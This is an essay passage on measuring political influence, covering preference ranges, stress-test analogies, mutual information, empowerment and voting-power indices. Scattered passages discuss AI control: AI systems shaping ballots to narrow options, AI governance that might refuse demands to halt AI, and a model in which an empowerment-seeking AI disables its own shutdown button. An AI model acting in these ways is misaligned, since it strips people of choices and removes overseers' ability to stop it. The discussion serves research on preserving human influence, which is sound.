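For example, suppose that support for a law ranges from 55% to 75% across districts and every legislator votes yes. They have all followed their district's majority, so congruence is 100%. But the slope is zero, because legislators from districts with more support were no more likely to vote yes. If support had been below 50% in some districts and their legislators had voted no, the slope would have been positive, even though legislators followed the same rule. As with the Sobol indices, measured responsiveness depends on the range of opinion in the data.

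The laws in Matsusaka's data are also unusual, because a legislature had to pass each one and opponents had to force a public vote on it. Gilens's proposals were selected differently, since each had to interest a pollster. Another reader of Gelman's post suspects that few proposals become live issues without support from at least some of the richest 1%. If that is right, a record of live issues would overstate ordinary people's influence, because it would omit the proposals that never became live. Enns also thinks researchers should study who decides what gets onto the agenda.

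Shifts of 20 points or more were rare in the polls and usually took years, so there are few examples of how a government responds to a sudden change of that size, and none of how it responds to a preference that nobody has held before. Suppose the town council keeps records of 200 past proposals about roads, parks and fees, and a researcher finds that adoption rises steeply with support. The researcher could use this relationship to predict what would happen if 80% of residents wanted to abolish the council, but the records don't show how the council treats a proposal to abolish itself.

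## Realistic or arbitrary preferences: which changes to consider

The importance of how the council would treat a proposal to abolish itself depends on what we want to know. It may have no practical importance if 80% of residents will never want abolition, but if influence means being able to get something different, it may matter more than all 200 proposals on file.

A realistic range contains the preferences that people might plausibly come to hold within some period. An arbitrary range contains any preferences, including ones nobody has ever held. For the street vote, a realistic range over the next two years might run from 30% to 50% support, while the arbitrary range runs from 0 to 100%. The arbitrary range grows quickly with more options, since a single voter can rank ten rival plans for the street in 3,628,800 ways.

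A wider range can make a system look better or worse, depending on the question. If we ask whether *any* change in preferences would alter the outcome, widening the range can only change the answer from no to yes, as it does for the street vote, where 50% support isn't quite enough. If we ask whether the outcome would follow *every* change, widening the range can only change the answer from yes to no. The parks council follows only small changes, so it passes this test on a narrow range and fails it on a wide one.

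### The case for realistic preferences

The argument for a realistic range has two premises. People should be able to learn from a measure of influence what they can actually get, and what they can get depends only on how the system treats the preferences they might come to hold. If both are true, there is no reason to include preferences that nobody will have.

The first premise is reasonable for someone deciding whether to spend a year campaigning about the street. The third premise is the weakest, because people decide what to ask for partly by guessing what would be refused. How a council would treat a demand can therefore explain why nobody makes it.

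*Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) seems to support considering realistic preference changes rather than arbitrary ones. It calls a causal claim sensitive if the claim is true in the actual circumstances but would fail under small changes to them. The claim that a thrown rock broke a bottle is insensitive to a slight change in the wind, since the bottle would still have broken. A steel barrier would have stopped the rock, but most people would not count that against the claim because the barrier is too far-fetched. Woodward lists several factors that affect this judgement, including how improbable a change is and whether it would require altering institutions that are normally stable.

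The corresponding idea in Woodward's earlier book on causation is a "serious possibility". *Making Things Happen*, a thesis about that book (van der Galiën, 2018), explains it with an example from the philosopher Michael McDermott. Someone catches a cricket ball that was heading for a brick wall with a window behind it. The catch would have saved the window if the wall had not been there, but nobody takes seriously the possibility of the wall vanishing. Seriousness comes in degrees, and it depends on customs, expectations and moral requirements as well as on probability.

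Similarly, suppose the town's voters reject the street closure, but the mayor would have vetoed it anyway. Their vote would have made the difference only under a different mayor. If there is an election next year, a different mayor is a much more serious possibility than a vanishing wall.

But Woodward's restriction applies to the surroundings of a cause, such as the wall or the mayor, not to the cause itself. For him, one thing causes another if *some* possible change in the first would change the second when nothing else interferes. A switch that turns on a lamp at 90 degrees controls the lamp, even if turning the switch from 30 to 60 degrees does nothing. Van der Galiën reports that the change need not even be physically possible, as long as it makes logical and conceptual sense. Applied to influence, this suggests keeping the rest of society realistic while varying preferences as widely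 as we like.

Woodward also answers the worry that "far-fetched" is subjective. Two people who disagree about whether a steel barrier is far-fetched can still agree that it would have stopped the rock. Similarly, researchers who disagree about whether 80% of residents could ever want to abolish the council may agree about what the council would do if that many did. If researchers publish the range of preference changes they used, readers can judge whether it is plausible.

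### When power decides what is realistic

Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that the usual way to find realistic preferences, looking at what people already ask for, misses part of how power works. Those who benefit from current arrangements can keep politics to safe issues by shaping a community's values, institutions and procedures, so that some grievances never come up for decision. Bachrach and Baratz called this nondecision-making.

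Bachrach and Baratz took an example from a study of "Springdale", a pseudonym for a small American town. The school administrators there had real grievances, but they kept quiet because they knew that the town's leaders held different values and settled every issue by unanimous vote. A range drawn from the issues before the town would have left out what the administrators already wanted. Bachrach and Baratz also point to the demands of Black Americans in the South, which had long been kept off the agenda and had only recently become a public issue when they wrote.

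A private survey would fix the Springdale problem by asking people what they want instead of what they have petitioned for. It might not be enough where people have stopped forming such wishes. The political scientist John Gaventa's 1980 book studied an Appalachian mining valley where an outside company owned most of the land and residents rarely protested about severe poverty. Gaventa argued that repeated defeats had taught people not to challenge the company, and that over time this affected what they thought possible. A survey of the valley in a quiet year could have recorded this resignation as contentment.

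*Nondecisions and Power* (Debnam, 1975) gives reasons for caution about this objection. It argues that the concept of a nondecision suggests where researchers might look but is not a useful analytical tool. The concept mixes issues that someone covertly suppresses with issues that fail to arise because of a community's general habits and values. It can also become impossible to refute if a researcher treats every absence of protest as proof of power. Bachrach and Baratz had already answered that a latent grievance is visible even though a nondecision is not, which works for Springdale and less well for the valley.

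To measure influence, we can ask what would happen if people wanted something and said so, often without knowing who suppressed the demand or whether anyone meant to. But the objection does show that we shouldn't exclude a demand from the range merely because nobody is making it.

Public opinion can also move much further than first seemed plausible. Gallup found that support for legal same-sex marriage among Americans rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. A researcher in 1996 who considered only the next few years would reasonably have excluded majority support from the range.

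### The case for arbitrary preferences

John Locke described a man who is happy to stay in a room and doesn't know that the door is locked. He gets what he wants, but he couldn't leave if he changed his mind. The argument for an arbitrary range similarly treats influence as a capacity that people have or lack whether or not they use it. Boudreaux takes this view of agency in the interview with RAND, calling it "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also distinguishes two ways of losing control, the inability to set or reset goals and the misalignment of goals, and the man in the room has only the first problem.

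Decisive coalitions are one way to describe such a capacity. They come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition $C$ is decisive for option $x$ over option $y$ if the group chooses $x$ over $y$ whenever everyone in $C$ prefers $x$, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. The definition covers every possible set of preferences, so nobody has to predict which ones people will hold.

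Moon and Boudreaux use this framework to track three routes by which AI could reduce human influence, and the town shows how each would affect the coalitions. Under majority rule, every group of 501 voters is a minimal decisive coalition, so the town has about 5 × 10²⁹⁹ of them. The first route is disenfranchisement, in which humans drop out of the decision. If only 101 people still vote, 51 of them are enough. The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems get votes. If the town gives 200 AI systems a vote each, a majority rises to 601, which makes power look more widely spread. But if the AI systems all vote together, they need only 401 humans to join them. The size of the smallest coalition would mislead us here, and we would have to look at who belongs to it.

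The third route is agenda control, in which AI systems influence which options people can choose from. Suppose an AI system drafts a ballot that offers only keeping the street as it is or adding more parking. Any 501 voters can still decide between the two, but no number of voters can close the street. Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three routes, because people would not know about the options the AI left out. It also undermines the realistic range, since residents who have never heard of closing the street are unlikely to tell a pollster they want it. A calculation of decisive coalitions avoids this problem only if it includes options missing from the ballot.

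In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. An AI system that settled everything alone would be such a coalition. Moon and Boudreaux propose using the distance from this state to monitor the loss of human influence.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems themselves. It models a deployed system as a social choice function, which takes the preferences of everyone concerned and returns a decision, so that we can judge the system by axioms, or conditions on the function. One standard axiom is that if everyone prefers $x$ to $y$, the function must not choose $y$. A system could satisfy this for all preferences recorded so far and still violate it for others, so past behaviour can show that a system violates an axiom but can't prove that it satisfies one.

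### Three objections to including every preference

The first objection is that we have no evidence about how a system would respond to demands it has never faced. A written rule partly solves this, but people may not follow it. Suppose 501 voters are entitled to abolish the council, while the council pays the police and keeps the keys to the town hall. The voters are a decisive coalition on paper, but they are one in practice only if the council would leave. A calculation of which coalitions are decisive is therefore only as accurate as its description of who decides in practice.

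Some preferences are also impossible to satisfy. Suppose a third of the voters rank three plans A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever plan the council picks, two thirds would rather have a different one. This is a serious problem for congruence but less so for responsiveness, because the council could still switch to A if some voters in the last group came to prefer it. Other wishes, such as an end to winter, would not change the outcome under any government. They lower every system's score for reasons unrelated to who has influence, so we should compare each system with the most responsive one possible.

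The third objection is that a good system should refuse some demands. If 80% of residents wanted to take away a minority's rights, a constitution that stopped them would make the town less responsive, but most people would think the constitution made the town better.

Sometimes the refusal also protects influence. Suppose the town has no constitution, and 501 voters take the vote away from the other 500. A majority of 251 can then do the same to the remaining 250. After ten such votes, only two voters are left, and they have to agree on everything. The town has granted every majority's wish and reached the end state in Moon and Boudreaux's model. A constitution that blocked the first vote would have refused one majority's demand but kept the town responsive to all 1,001 people later.

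This reasoning doesn't cover every right. A majority could ban a minority's religion without taking away anyone's vote. It seems better to keep such demands in the range, report which ones the system would refuse and why, and accept that responsiveness is not the only thing that makes a government good. If we dropped them, the measurer would have to decide which demands a government may properly refuse, and governments would want inconvenient ones excluded.

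### Severe but plausible changes

Bank regulators face a similar choice when they design stress tests. They look for scenarios that are severe but plausible, because nearly every bank would pass a test based only on ordinary years and none would pass one based on the end of the economy. They then estimate whether each bank would have enough capital to survive those scenarios.

In the spring of 2009, American regulators tested the 19 largest banking companies against a recession in which unemployment averaged 8.9% that year and 10.3% the next. They concluded that ten of the companies needed a total of about $75 billion in extra capital. The Federal Reserve later made such tests annual. Under a policy it adopted in 2013, the severe scenario would usually raise unemployment by 3 to 5 percentage points, or to at least 10% if that was higher. The minimum matters when unemployment is low. If it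 is 4%, a rise of 4 points would reach only 8%, so the scenario would raise it by 6 points instead.

We could write a similar rule for preferences. Suppose the severe scenario raises support for a proposal by 20 points, or to 60% if that is higher. Shifts of 20 points are rare but do happen. Support for closing the street would go from 40% to 60%, and the town would close it. A proposal with 15% support would also go to 60%, because at 35% we could not test whether a majority would get its way. That is a rise of 45 points, about as large as the change on same-sex marriage, so the 60% minimum suits only tests with a horizon of decades.

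Bank scenarios also specify many variables together, such as unemployment, house prices and share prices, so that they are consistent with one another. A preference scenario should do the same. If 60% of residents come to want free buses, we have to say whether they would also accept a tax to pay for them. This removes much of the problem of impossible demands.

Regulators have often misjudged what was plausible, though. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, higher than in the first year of their adverse scenario. In February 2020 the Federal Reserve published a severe scenario in which unemployment peaked at 10%, but actual unemployment exceeded 14% that April. Scenarios can also be severe in the wrong direction. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It had not yet had to take the annual test, but the test would probably have missed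 the danger, because the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had rates falling or staying low. Similarly, if a town tests only demands for more spending, it won't learn about the effects of demands for less.

The comparison is weakest on how to calculate the result. A regulator can estimate a bank's losses from its loans and past default rates. Nobody has a comparable record of how governments treat large demands of a kind they have never faced, so researchers would have to rely on legal rules, similar cases elsewhere and judgement. Severe but plausible scenarios reduce this lack of evidence but don't remove it. They are still the most useful of the three ranges for most purposes, provided that researchers don't base them on what people currently dare to ask for.

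### A government that has never faced a large demand

Suppose a government has received 1,000 small requests over twenty years, such as for longer park hours or a new bus stop, and has granted every one. If future requests are like these, we can be about 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than 0.3% of them. We can't infer from this whether it would grant a request to halve the police budget or replace the leadership.

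The perfect record may not even show that the government does what people want. Bachrach and Baratz describe the political scientist Carl Friedrich's "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills it will like may see all of them pass without having any power over Congress. Citizens may do the same. If they have 1,500 wishes and request only the 1,000 they expect the government to grant, it grants every request but only two thirds of the wishes.

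Two governments could have this same record even though one would give way if most citizens demanded new leaders and the other would arrest the organisers.

| Range | First government | Second government | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small requests like those on record | Grants all | Grants all | 1,000 past requests |
| Severe but plausible demands, such as halving the police budget | Gives way | Refuses | Laws, similar governments, private surveys |
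| Any demand, including replacing the leadership | Gives way, except where it can't | Refuses all that threaten it | Mostly who controls elections, money and force |

Like the two parks councils, these governments look the same to a measurer who bases the range on past requests. A measurer who uses either of the two wider ranges can tell them apart, but only with evidence from outside the record. One check is whether any group of citizens could remove the leaders without the leaders' consent. If no group could, even the first government's willingness to give way depends on the goodwill of its current leaders, which their successors might not share. Another check is how the government handled its largest requests. If it granted a bus stop in a week but took three years to grant a new school and attached several conditions, a request to halve the police budget may well fail.

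AI systems that ran much of a society's government and economy could have a similar record if no one had ever asked them for anything that conflicted with their continued operation. The clearest demand of that kind is a collective wish to halt or reverse the use of AI, which a later section considers.

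## How the probabilities given to preferences affect the measure

Two people who consider the same range of preferences can still get different amounts of influence if they give those preferences different probabilities. Unless they report the outcome for every preference, they have to average the outcomes, and the average depends on these probabilities, as it did for the rises of 5 and 15 points in the town.

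The same problem comes up for causes of any kind. Philosophers of science call a cause specific if its different states produce different effects, as a dial's do and an on-off switch's mostly don't. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) show in *Measuring Causal Specificity* that this property is not well defined until we assign probabilities to the states of the cause. They measure it with a tool from information theory that also works for the town.

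### Mutual information

The unit of information is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin before it lands. If an outcome happens with probability $q$, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is

$$H(q) = q\log_2\frac{1}{q} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

Each logarithm measures how surprising a result would be, and $H$ is the average surprise. $H$ is 1 bit when $q$ is one half and 0 when the result is certain.

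Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. For preferences $P$ and an outcome $Y$,

$$I(P;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid P),$$

where $H(Y)$ is our uncertainty about the outcome before we learn what people want, and $H(Y \mid P)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Under majority rule, the level of support determines the result, so the mutual information between them is $H(q)$, where $q$ is the probability of a majority. If support is as likely to be above half as below it, the mutual information is 1 bit. If support is above half only 2% of the time, it is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.029 = 0.14 bits. The rule is the same in both cases, but in the second we could guess that the street will stay open and be right 98% of the time, so we would rarely learn anything new from a poll.

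### Four ways to choose the weights

The table gives the mutual information, in bits, for the town's majority vote, for the same vote when the mayor vetoes half of all proposals regardless of the result, and for a mayor who decides alone without considering opinion. The observed frequencies are invented and describe a town where support has exceeded half 2% of the time.

| Weights on support | Chance of a majority | Majority rule | Majority rule with a veto | Mayor alone |
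|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every level of support | 50% | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Observed frequencies | 2% | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Half equal, half observed | 26% | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Those that maximise the result | 50%, or 40% with the veto | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |

All four rows put the three systems in the same order, but weights can also reverse an order. Suppose one town closes its street if support reaches 50%, and another if it reaches 70%. If support is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%, opinion carries 1 bit in the first town and 0.88 bits in the second. If support is equally likely to take any value from 60% to 80%, the first town always closes its street, so opinion carries 0 bits there and 1 bit in the second town.

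Equal weights are the usual choice when nobody knows which preferences are likely. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (Janzing, 2021) states the principle behind this choice, which is that alternatives get the same probability if we have no reason to prefer one over another. But it is hard to decide what counts as one alternative, and the decision changes the probabilities. If residents could want to close the street, leave it alone or add parking, equal weights give closure a probability of 1/3. If "leave it alone" is split into versions with and without a cycle lane, that probability falls to 1/4, though nobody's wishes have changed.

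Janzing also warns that the principle goes wrong when we apply it to causes and effects together. Suppose we give equal weight to four combinations, in which a majority does or doesn't want the street closed and the street closes or stays open. The probability of a majority is then 1/2. If we learn that the street never closes without a majority, three combinations remain, and equal weights now give a majority a probability of 2/3. But this rule isn't evidence of how many people want the street closed. We should therefore assign weights to preferences before we consider outcomes.

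Weighting preferences by their observed frequencies avoids arbitrary probabilities and is right for predicting how much opinion will matter if things go on as before. It also gives a low score to voters who could close the street tomorrow but seldom want to. Griffiths and colleagues consider the same choice for biological causes, where every state of a cause can be treated as equally likely or weighted by how often it occurs. If every cell contains the enzyme that copies genes, actual frequencies give the enzyme no specificity, although removing it would stop the copying. They also raise several difficulties for the claim that genes are more specific causes than other parts of the cell. Weber (2017) tries to answer these difficulties in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* For human influence, observed frequencies also leave out wishes people keep to themselves.

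A mixture suits someone who finds several distributions plausible. It gives 0.83 bits, well above the 0.57 average of the two rows it combines, because not knowing which distribution is right makes the vote harder to predict. It is better to report the value for each distribution separately. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) describes a way to do this with little extra computation for Sobol indices, the shares of an outcome's variance due to different inputs. Researchers run the model once on inputs drawn from the mixture, then reweight those runs to get the indices under each candidate distribution. They still have to list the candidates, which Hart and Gremaud call challenging in practice.

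### The maximum over all weights

We can also choose the probabilities that maximize the mutual information. This maximum is called the channel capacity, because it is the most information that a communication channel can carry. For majority rule, it is 1 bit whether support passes half often or rarely.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, used this maximum to define how much control an animal, person or robot has over what it perceives. If $A$ is a sequence of the agent's actions and $S$ is what the agent senses afterwards,

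$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S),$$

where the maximum is over all probabilities $p(a)$ of taking each sequence. They wanted a measure that would apply to any creature, without a separate goal for each. Their examples include the board game Othello, where play improved when people learned to value positions that left them more possible moves.

Klyubin and colleagues also give a causal reason for using the maximum. The mutual information between opinion and policy is the same in both directions, so we can't tell from it alone which influenced the other. Capacity assumes complete control over the input. To apply it to the town, we have to imagine setting support to any level and seeing what the town does, as in the counterfactual test.

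Contentment can't lower the maximum, which is zero only if no change in preferences would affect the outcome. But the maximum doesn't reflect how hard an outcome is to reach. A rule that closes the street only if all 1,001 voters agree also scores 1 bit, because the probabilities that maximise the measure make unanimous agreement happen half the time. The maximum also counts trivial control. If residents could choose among 1,024 colour schemes for the town's website, that choice would score 10 bits, ten times as much as the street vote. Klyubin and colleagues accept a similar result for animals. If an animal living in the dark can make a flash that its eyes detect, empowerment favours keeping both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they are useful.

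### How far the weights move Sobol indices

In the town with the veto, opinion's first-order index was 1/3 when the mayor signed half of all proposals. The index rises to 0.82 if the mayor signs nine in ten and falls to 0.05 if the mayor signs one in ten. In all three cases the mayor can either sign or refuse, and the probabilities given to opinion are the same. The voters' measured influence can therefore depend on the probabilities given to somebody else's preferences.

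With many inputs, it is hard to guess which weights matter. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) gives a way to find out. Hart and Gremaud start with an ordinary set of model runs and calculate how a Sobol' index would respond to slightly more or less weight on each part of each input's range. They then shift the weights in the direction that changes the index most, and recompute it without running the model again by counting some of the existing runs more heavily than others. To keep the estimates reliable, they suggest accepting only shifts that increase the sampling error by at most 50%.

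One study tested how changing the probabilities affects the measured importance of each input, using a model of a spreading contaminant with nine uncertain inputs. When each input was equally likely to take any value within 30% of a best guess, the strength of the source was the most important. With the probabilities least favourable to it over the same ranges, it dropped to fifth. With the most favourable, it was far ahead of the other eight, partly because these put more probability near the ends of its range. Three of the other inputs had little influence under any of the probabilities.

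Public opinion that swings between extremes would explain more of the variation in policy than opinion that stays near the middle, even if the government responded to both in the same way. Hart and Gremaud consider only weights fairly close to the starting ones, which protects against unrealistic worst cases. But a ranking that stays the same in their test might still change if majorities became common in a town where they had been rare.

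### Averaging over goals

Researchers in AI safety measure power by asking how well someone could achieve each of many goals, so they have to weight the goals. Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the world. Their measure, POWER, averages over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

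$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward that an agent starting in state $s$ could collect, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that.

Suppose the agent can move to any of three states and must then stay there. If the reward of each state is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, POWER is the average of the best of three rewards, which is 0.75. With only one state available, it is 0.5. If $\mathcal{D}$ instead always gives the first state a reward of 1, POWER is 1 with all three states available and stays at 1 if the agent loses the other two. So if we choose probabilities that assume people will go on wanting what they have, POWER doesn't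 fall when they lose the alternatives. Turner and colleagues reduce their dependence on any one distribution by proving claims that hold for most of the distributions made by swapping which states get which rewards.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that AI systems could use to protect human power. For each possible goal $g$, they take the probability $C_g$ that a person would reach it if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The person's power is

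$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is greater than 1 and they suggest 2. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits. With $\zeta = 2$, two certain goals are worth 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each are worth 0 bits, so the measure rewards reliability.

This formula contains no probabilities of goals, so in effect it gives every goal on the list equal weight. Heitzig and Potham don't want an AI system to rely on guesses about what people want, because goals change and are hard to identify. The weighting therefore depends on how the list divides up goals, and splitting one goal into several raises its importance, as with the cycle lane. They also suggest a middle course, in which the system forms beliefs about people's goals and averages over those. The more it learned about their goals, the more it would act like an ordinary assistant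 and the less it would protect options that people don't currently want.

Weights can also express how much a goal matters, which may have little to do with how probable it is. In one of Heitzig and Potham's simple models, an AI system that favours actions that raise their measure usually disables a button that would destroy the system, because people could achieve less without its help. A measure that counts goals equally can rise even when people lose the option they would most regret losing.

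### The remote control with unlabelled buttons

Changing the weights doesn't fix every problem. Suppose the forum post's remote control to the universe has eight unlabelled buttons that lead to eight different worlds. Its owner has 3 bits of empowerment, the most that eight outcomes allow. POWER is high too, because it assumes an agent that acts optimally and so would know which button to press. But the owner doesn't know, so they get the world they want one time in eight.

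One remedy is to measure how much information a person's goal, rather than their action, carries about what happens. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) calls this goal revelation. The paper usually gives all goals equal probability, but allows observed frequencies where records exist. For the unlabelled remote, goal revelation is zero because the owner presses buttons at random regardless of their goal.

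But goal revelation fails if every button is labelled with the wrong world. Suppose someone who wants world 3 presses the button marked 3 and always gets world 4, and the other labels are shifted in the same way. Anyone watching could work out exactly what the person wanted, even though the person never gets it.

| Remote control | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of getting the world you want |
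|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1 |
| Wrong labels | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| No labels | 3 bits | 0 bits | 1/8 |

This is also a problem for the mutual information we calculated for the town. A council that closed the street whenever a majority *opposed* closing it would score 1 bit, as majority rule does, and opinion would have a Sobol index of 1. Both measures show that the outcome depends on preferences but not whether it moves with or against them, so we have to check the direction separately.

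Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment sets an upper bound on goal revelation, and that the ability to achieve goals sets a lower bound. If people can reliably get what they want, empowerment and goal revelation can't be low, but either can be high when people get nothing they want. In simulations of random environments, the three measures were correlated, but they agreed on which situation was best only about half the time.

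Real systems resemble the unlabelled remote when they offer more choices than people can handle. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, this person's power is highest, at 2.4 bits, when the menu has 19 options. With 100 options they would choose wrongly more often, and their power falls to 1.5 bits. Empowerment, which ignores mistakes, rises from 4.2 to 6.6 bits. A comment on the forum post similarly compares a piano with a programming language that can produce any sound wave. The language can produce more sounds, but most people could make better use of the piano.

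The objection is strongest when people have no chance to learn what the buttons do. Someone who could press each button, see the result and go back would soon know what they all do, and the 3 bits would then describe their power fairly well. Voters can learn this way from ordinary policies, but not from irreversible decisions. Heitzig and Potham's measure accounts for ignorance through its model of how people pursue their goals. If that model wrongly assumes that people know what the buttons do, the measure has the same flaw as POWER.

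### Weighting people as well as goals

A measure for a whole population also has to weight its members. Helping one person can reduce another's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives an example in which a bystander's actions could lead to several different futures until an AI assistant learned to help somebody else. After that, all of the bystander's actions led to the same future. An average over both people could fail to show the bystander's loss of influence.

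Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores $I_h$ into $-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$, which gives more weight to whoever has the least power, especially when $\xi$ is large. With $\xi = 3$, if eight people start with 1 bit each and one falls to 0, no gain to the other seven can make up for the loss.

In the town, however, adding up individual scores misses most of the voters' power. When support is 40%, no voter can change the result alone, so each has only one attainable outcome and scores 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham mention that we could instead calculate a group's power from the goals its members could reach together. Any 501 voters could then choose between two outcomes, which gives them 1 bit.

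## Whether people change their minds together or separately

Closing the street takes 501 votes, so at least 101 of the 601 opponents would have to change their minds. Suppose each opponent has a 5% chance of switching before the vote. If they decide separately, about 30 should switch, and the chance that at least 101 do is effectively zero. If they all follow the same newspaper and either all switch or all stay, the street has a 5% chance of closing. Each opponent is equally likely to switch in both cases, so we can't work out how often the town changes course from individual voters' chances alone.

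### How much average support can vary

Correlation measures how closely two things move together, where 0 means no tendency to do so and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose $n$ people each vote yes or no, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single vote, and any two votes have correlation $r$. To find the variance of average support $\bar X$, we add the variance of every vote to the covariance of every pair of votes and divide by $n^2$:

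$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right).$$

As the electorate grows, the term with $n$ shrinks towards zero, but $r$ stays the same size.

In an evenly divided electorate, $\sigma^2$ is 1/4. With a million voters and $r = 0$, the standard deviation of average support is 0.05 percentage points. With $r = 0.01$, it is about 5 points, a hundred times as large. Yet this correlation is so weak that two randomly chosen voters would agree 50.5% of the time instead of 50%.

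Anyone who assumes that voters are independent effectively rules out large collective changes, often without noticing. If a million voters each decided by an independent coin flip, the probability that support reached 60% would be less than $10^{-8700}$. If the correlation between any two voters is instead $r = 0.01$ and support follows a bell curve, support is at least 10 points away from one half about one time in twenty. Page and Shapiro found roughly 300 shifts of 10 points or more in American polls, which independent coin flips would almost never produce.

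Votes can be correlated even if nobody copies anyone else. Suppose everyone says yes with the same probability $p$, and a recession or a scandal can raise or lower $p$ for all of them. If $p$ has a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation between two votes is 0.01. The earlier calculation of a voter's chance of being decisive already involved a collective change, because it raised $p$ for everyone.

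### One voter's power under two assumptions

Two indices of voting power, the Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index, give very different answers for the town. The mathematician Philip Straffin showed that each index is the chance that a voter is decisive, under a different assumption about how people's opinions are related. Braham and Steffen (2002) set out both assumptions in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*.

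Under Straffin's independence assumption, each voter has a separate probability of saying yes, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Since we know nothing else about the voters, each vote is like a coin flip, so a voter in the town is decisive about 2.5% of the time, as calculated earlier. This probability is the voter's absolute Banzhaf index.

Under the homogeneity assumption, all the voters share one probability of voting yes, which is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Every count of yes votes among the other 1,000 people, from 0 to 1,000, is then equally likely. Only one of those 1,001 counts is a tie, so the chance of being decisive is about 0.1%. This chance is the voter's Shapley–Shubik index. *The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities* (1988) quotes Shapley and Shubik's different derivation, in which supporters of a bill vote in a random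 order and the person whose vote completes the majority gets the credit. Each of the town's 1,001 voters is equally likely to be the 501st, so the result is the same.

The homogeneity assumption implies a correlation of 1/3 between any two votes. The table adds an intermediate case where voters share a weaker common leaning that follows a bell curve around one half.

| Correlation between votes | Standard deviation of the town's support | Chance of being decisive in the town | Chance with 1,000,001 voters |
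|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Banzhaf) | 1.6 points | 1 in 40 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 0.01 | 5.2 points | 1 in 130 | 1 in 125,000 |
| 1/3 (Shapley–Shubik) | 29 points | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 1,000,001 |

In each successive row of the table, each voter is less likely to be decisive, but large changes in total support are more likely. The chance of being decisive is therefore a poor guide to what voters could do together. Suppose the town required 601 votes to close the street. Under independence, the proposal would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing, so public opinion would seem to have no effect. Under homogeneity, it would have a 40% chance.

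Social choice theorists often extend the independence assumption to rankings and call the result impartial culture. Each voter independently picks one of the possible rankings with equal probability, which is 1/6 for each ranking when there are three options. In a large electorate, each option then gets almost exactly a third of the first places, and every head-to-head contest is nearly tied. The assumption also affects how often we should expect cycles like the one among plans A, B and C, where every plan loses to another. With three options and many voters, cycles occur about 8.8% of the time under impartial culture. They occur 6.25% of the time if every possible tally of the six rankings is equally likely, which is the counterpart of homogeneity.

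The independence assumption gives equal weight to every combination of individual votes, while the homogeneity assumption gives equal weight to every possible vote total. In nearly all combinations, close to half the votes are in favor, so under independence the town's support is between 45% and 55% about 99.8% of the time.

Straffin also allowed for separate groups whose members share a leaning that is independent of the other groups' leanings. Suppose any two members of a committee of three can pass a proposal, and Ann and Bob share a leaning but Carol doesn't. Carol is decisive only when Ann and Bob disagree, which has a probability of 1/3. Ann is decisive when Bob and Carol disagree, which has a probability of 1/2, and the same goes for Bob. These probabilities stay the same if Carol has 34 of 100 votes and the others have 33 each, because any two members still have a majority. Braham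 and Steffen use cases like this to argue that more votes need not mean more power when we account for who tends to agree with whom.

### A test against real elections

Which assumption is used matters when designing political institutions. If voters decide independently, a voter's chance of being decisive falls in proportion to the square root of the number of voters. On this basis, Lionel Penrose argued in 1946 that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million. If the chance instead falls in proportion to the number of voters, the larger nation should have a hundred times as many.

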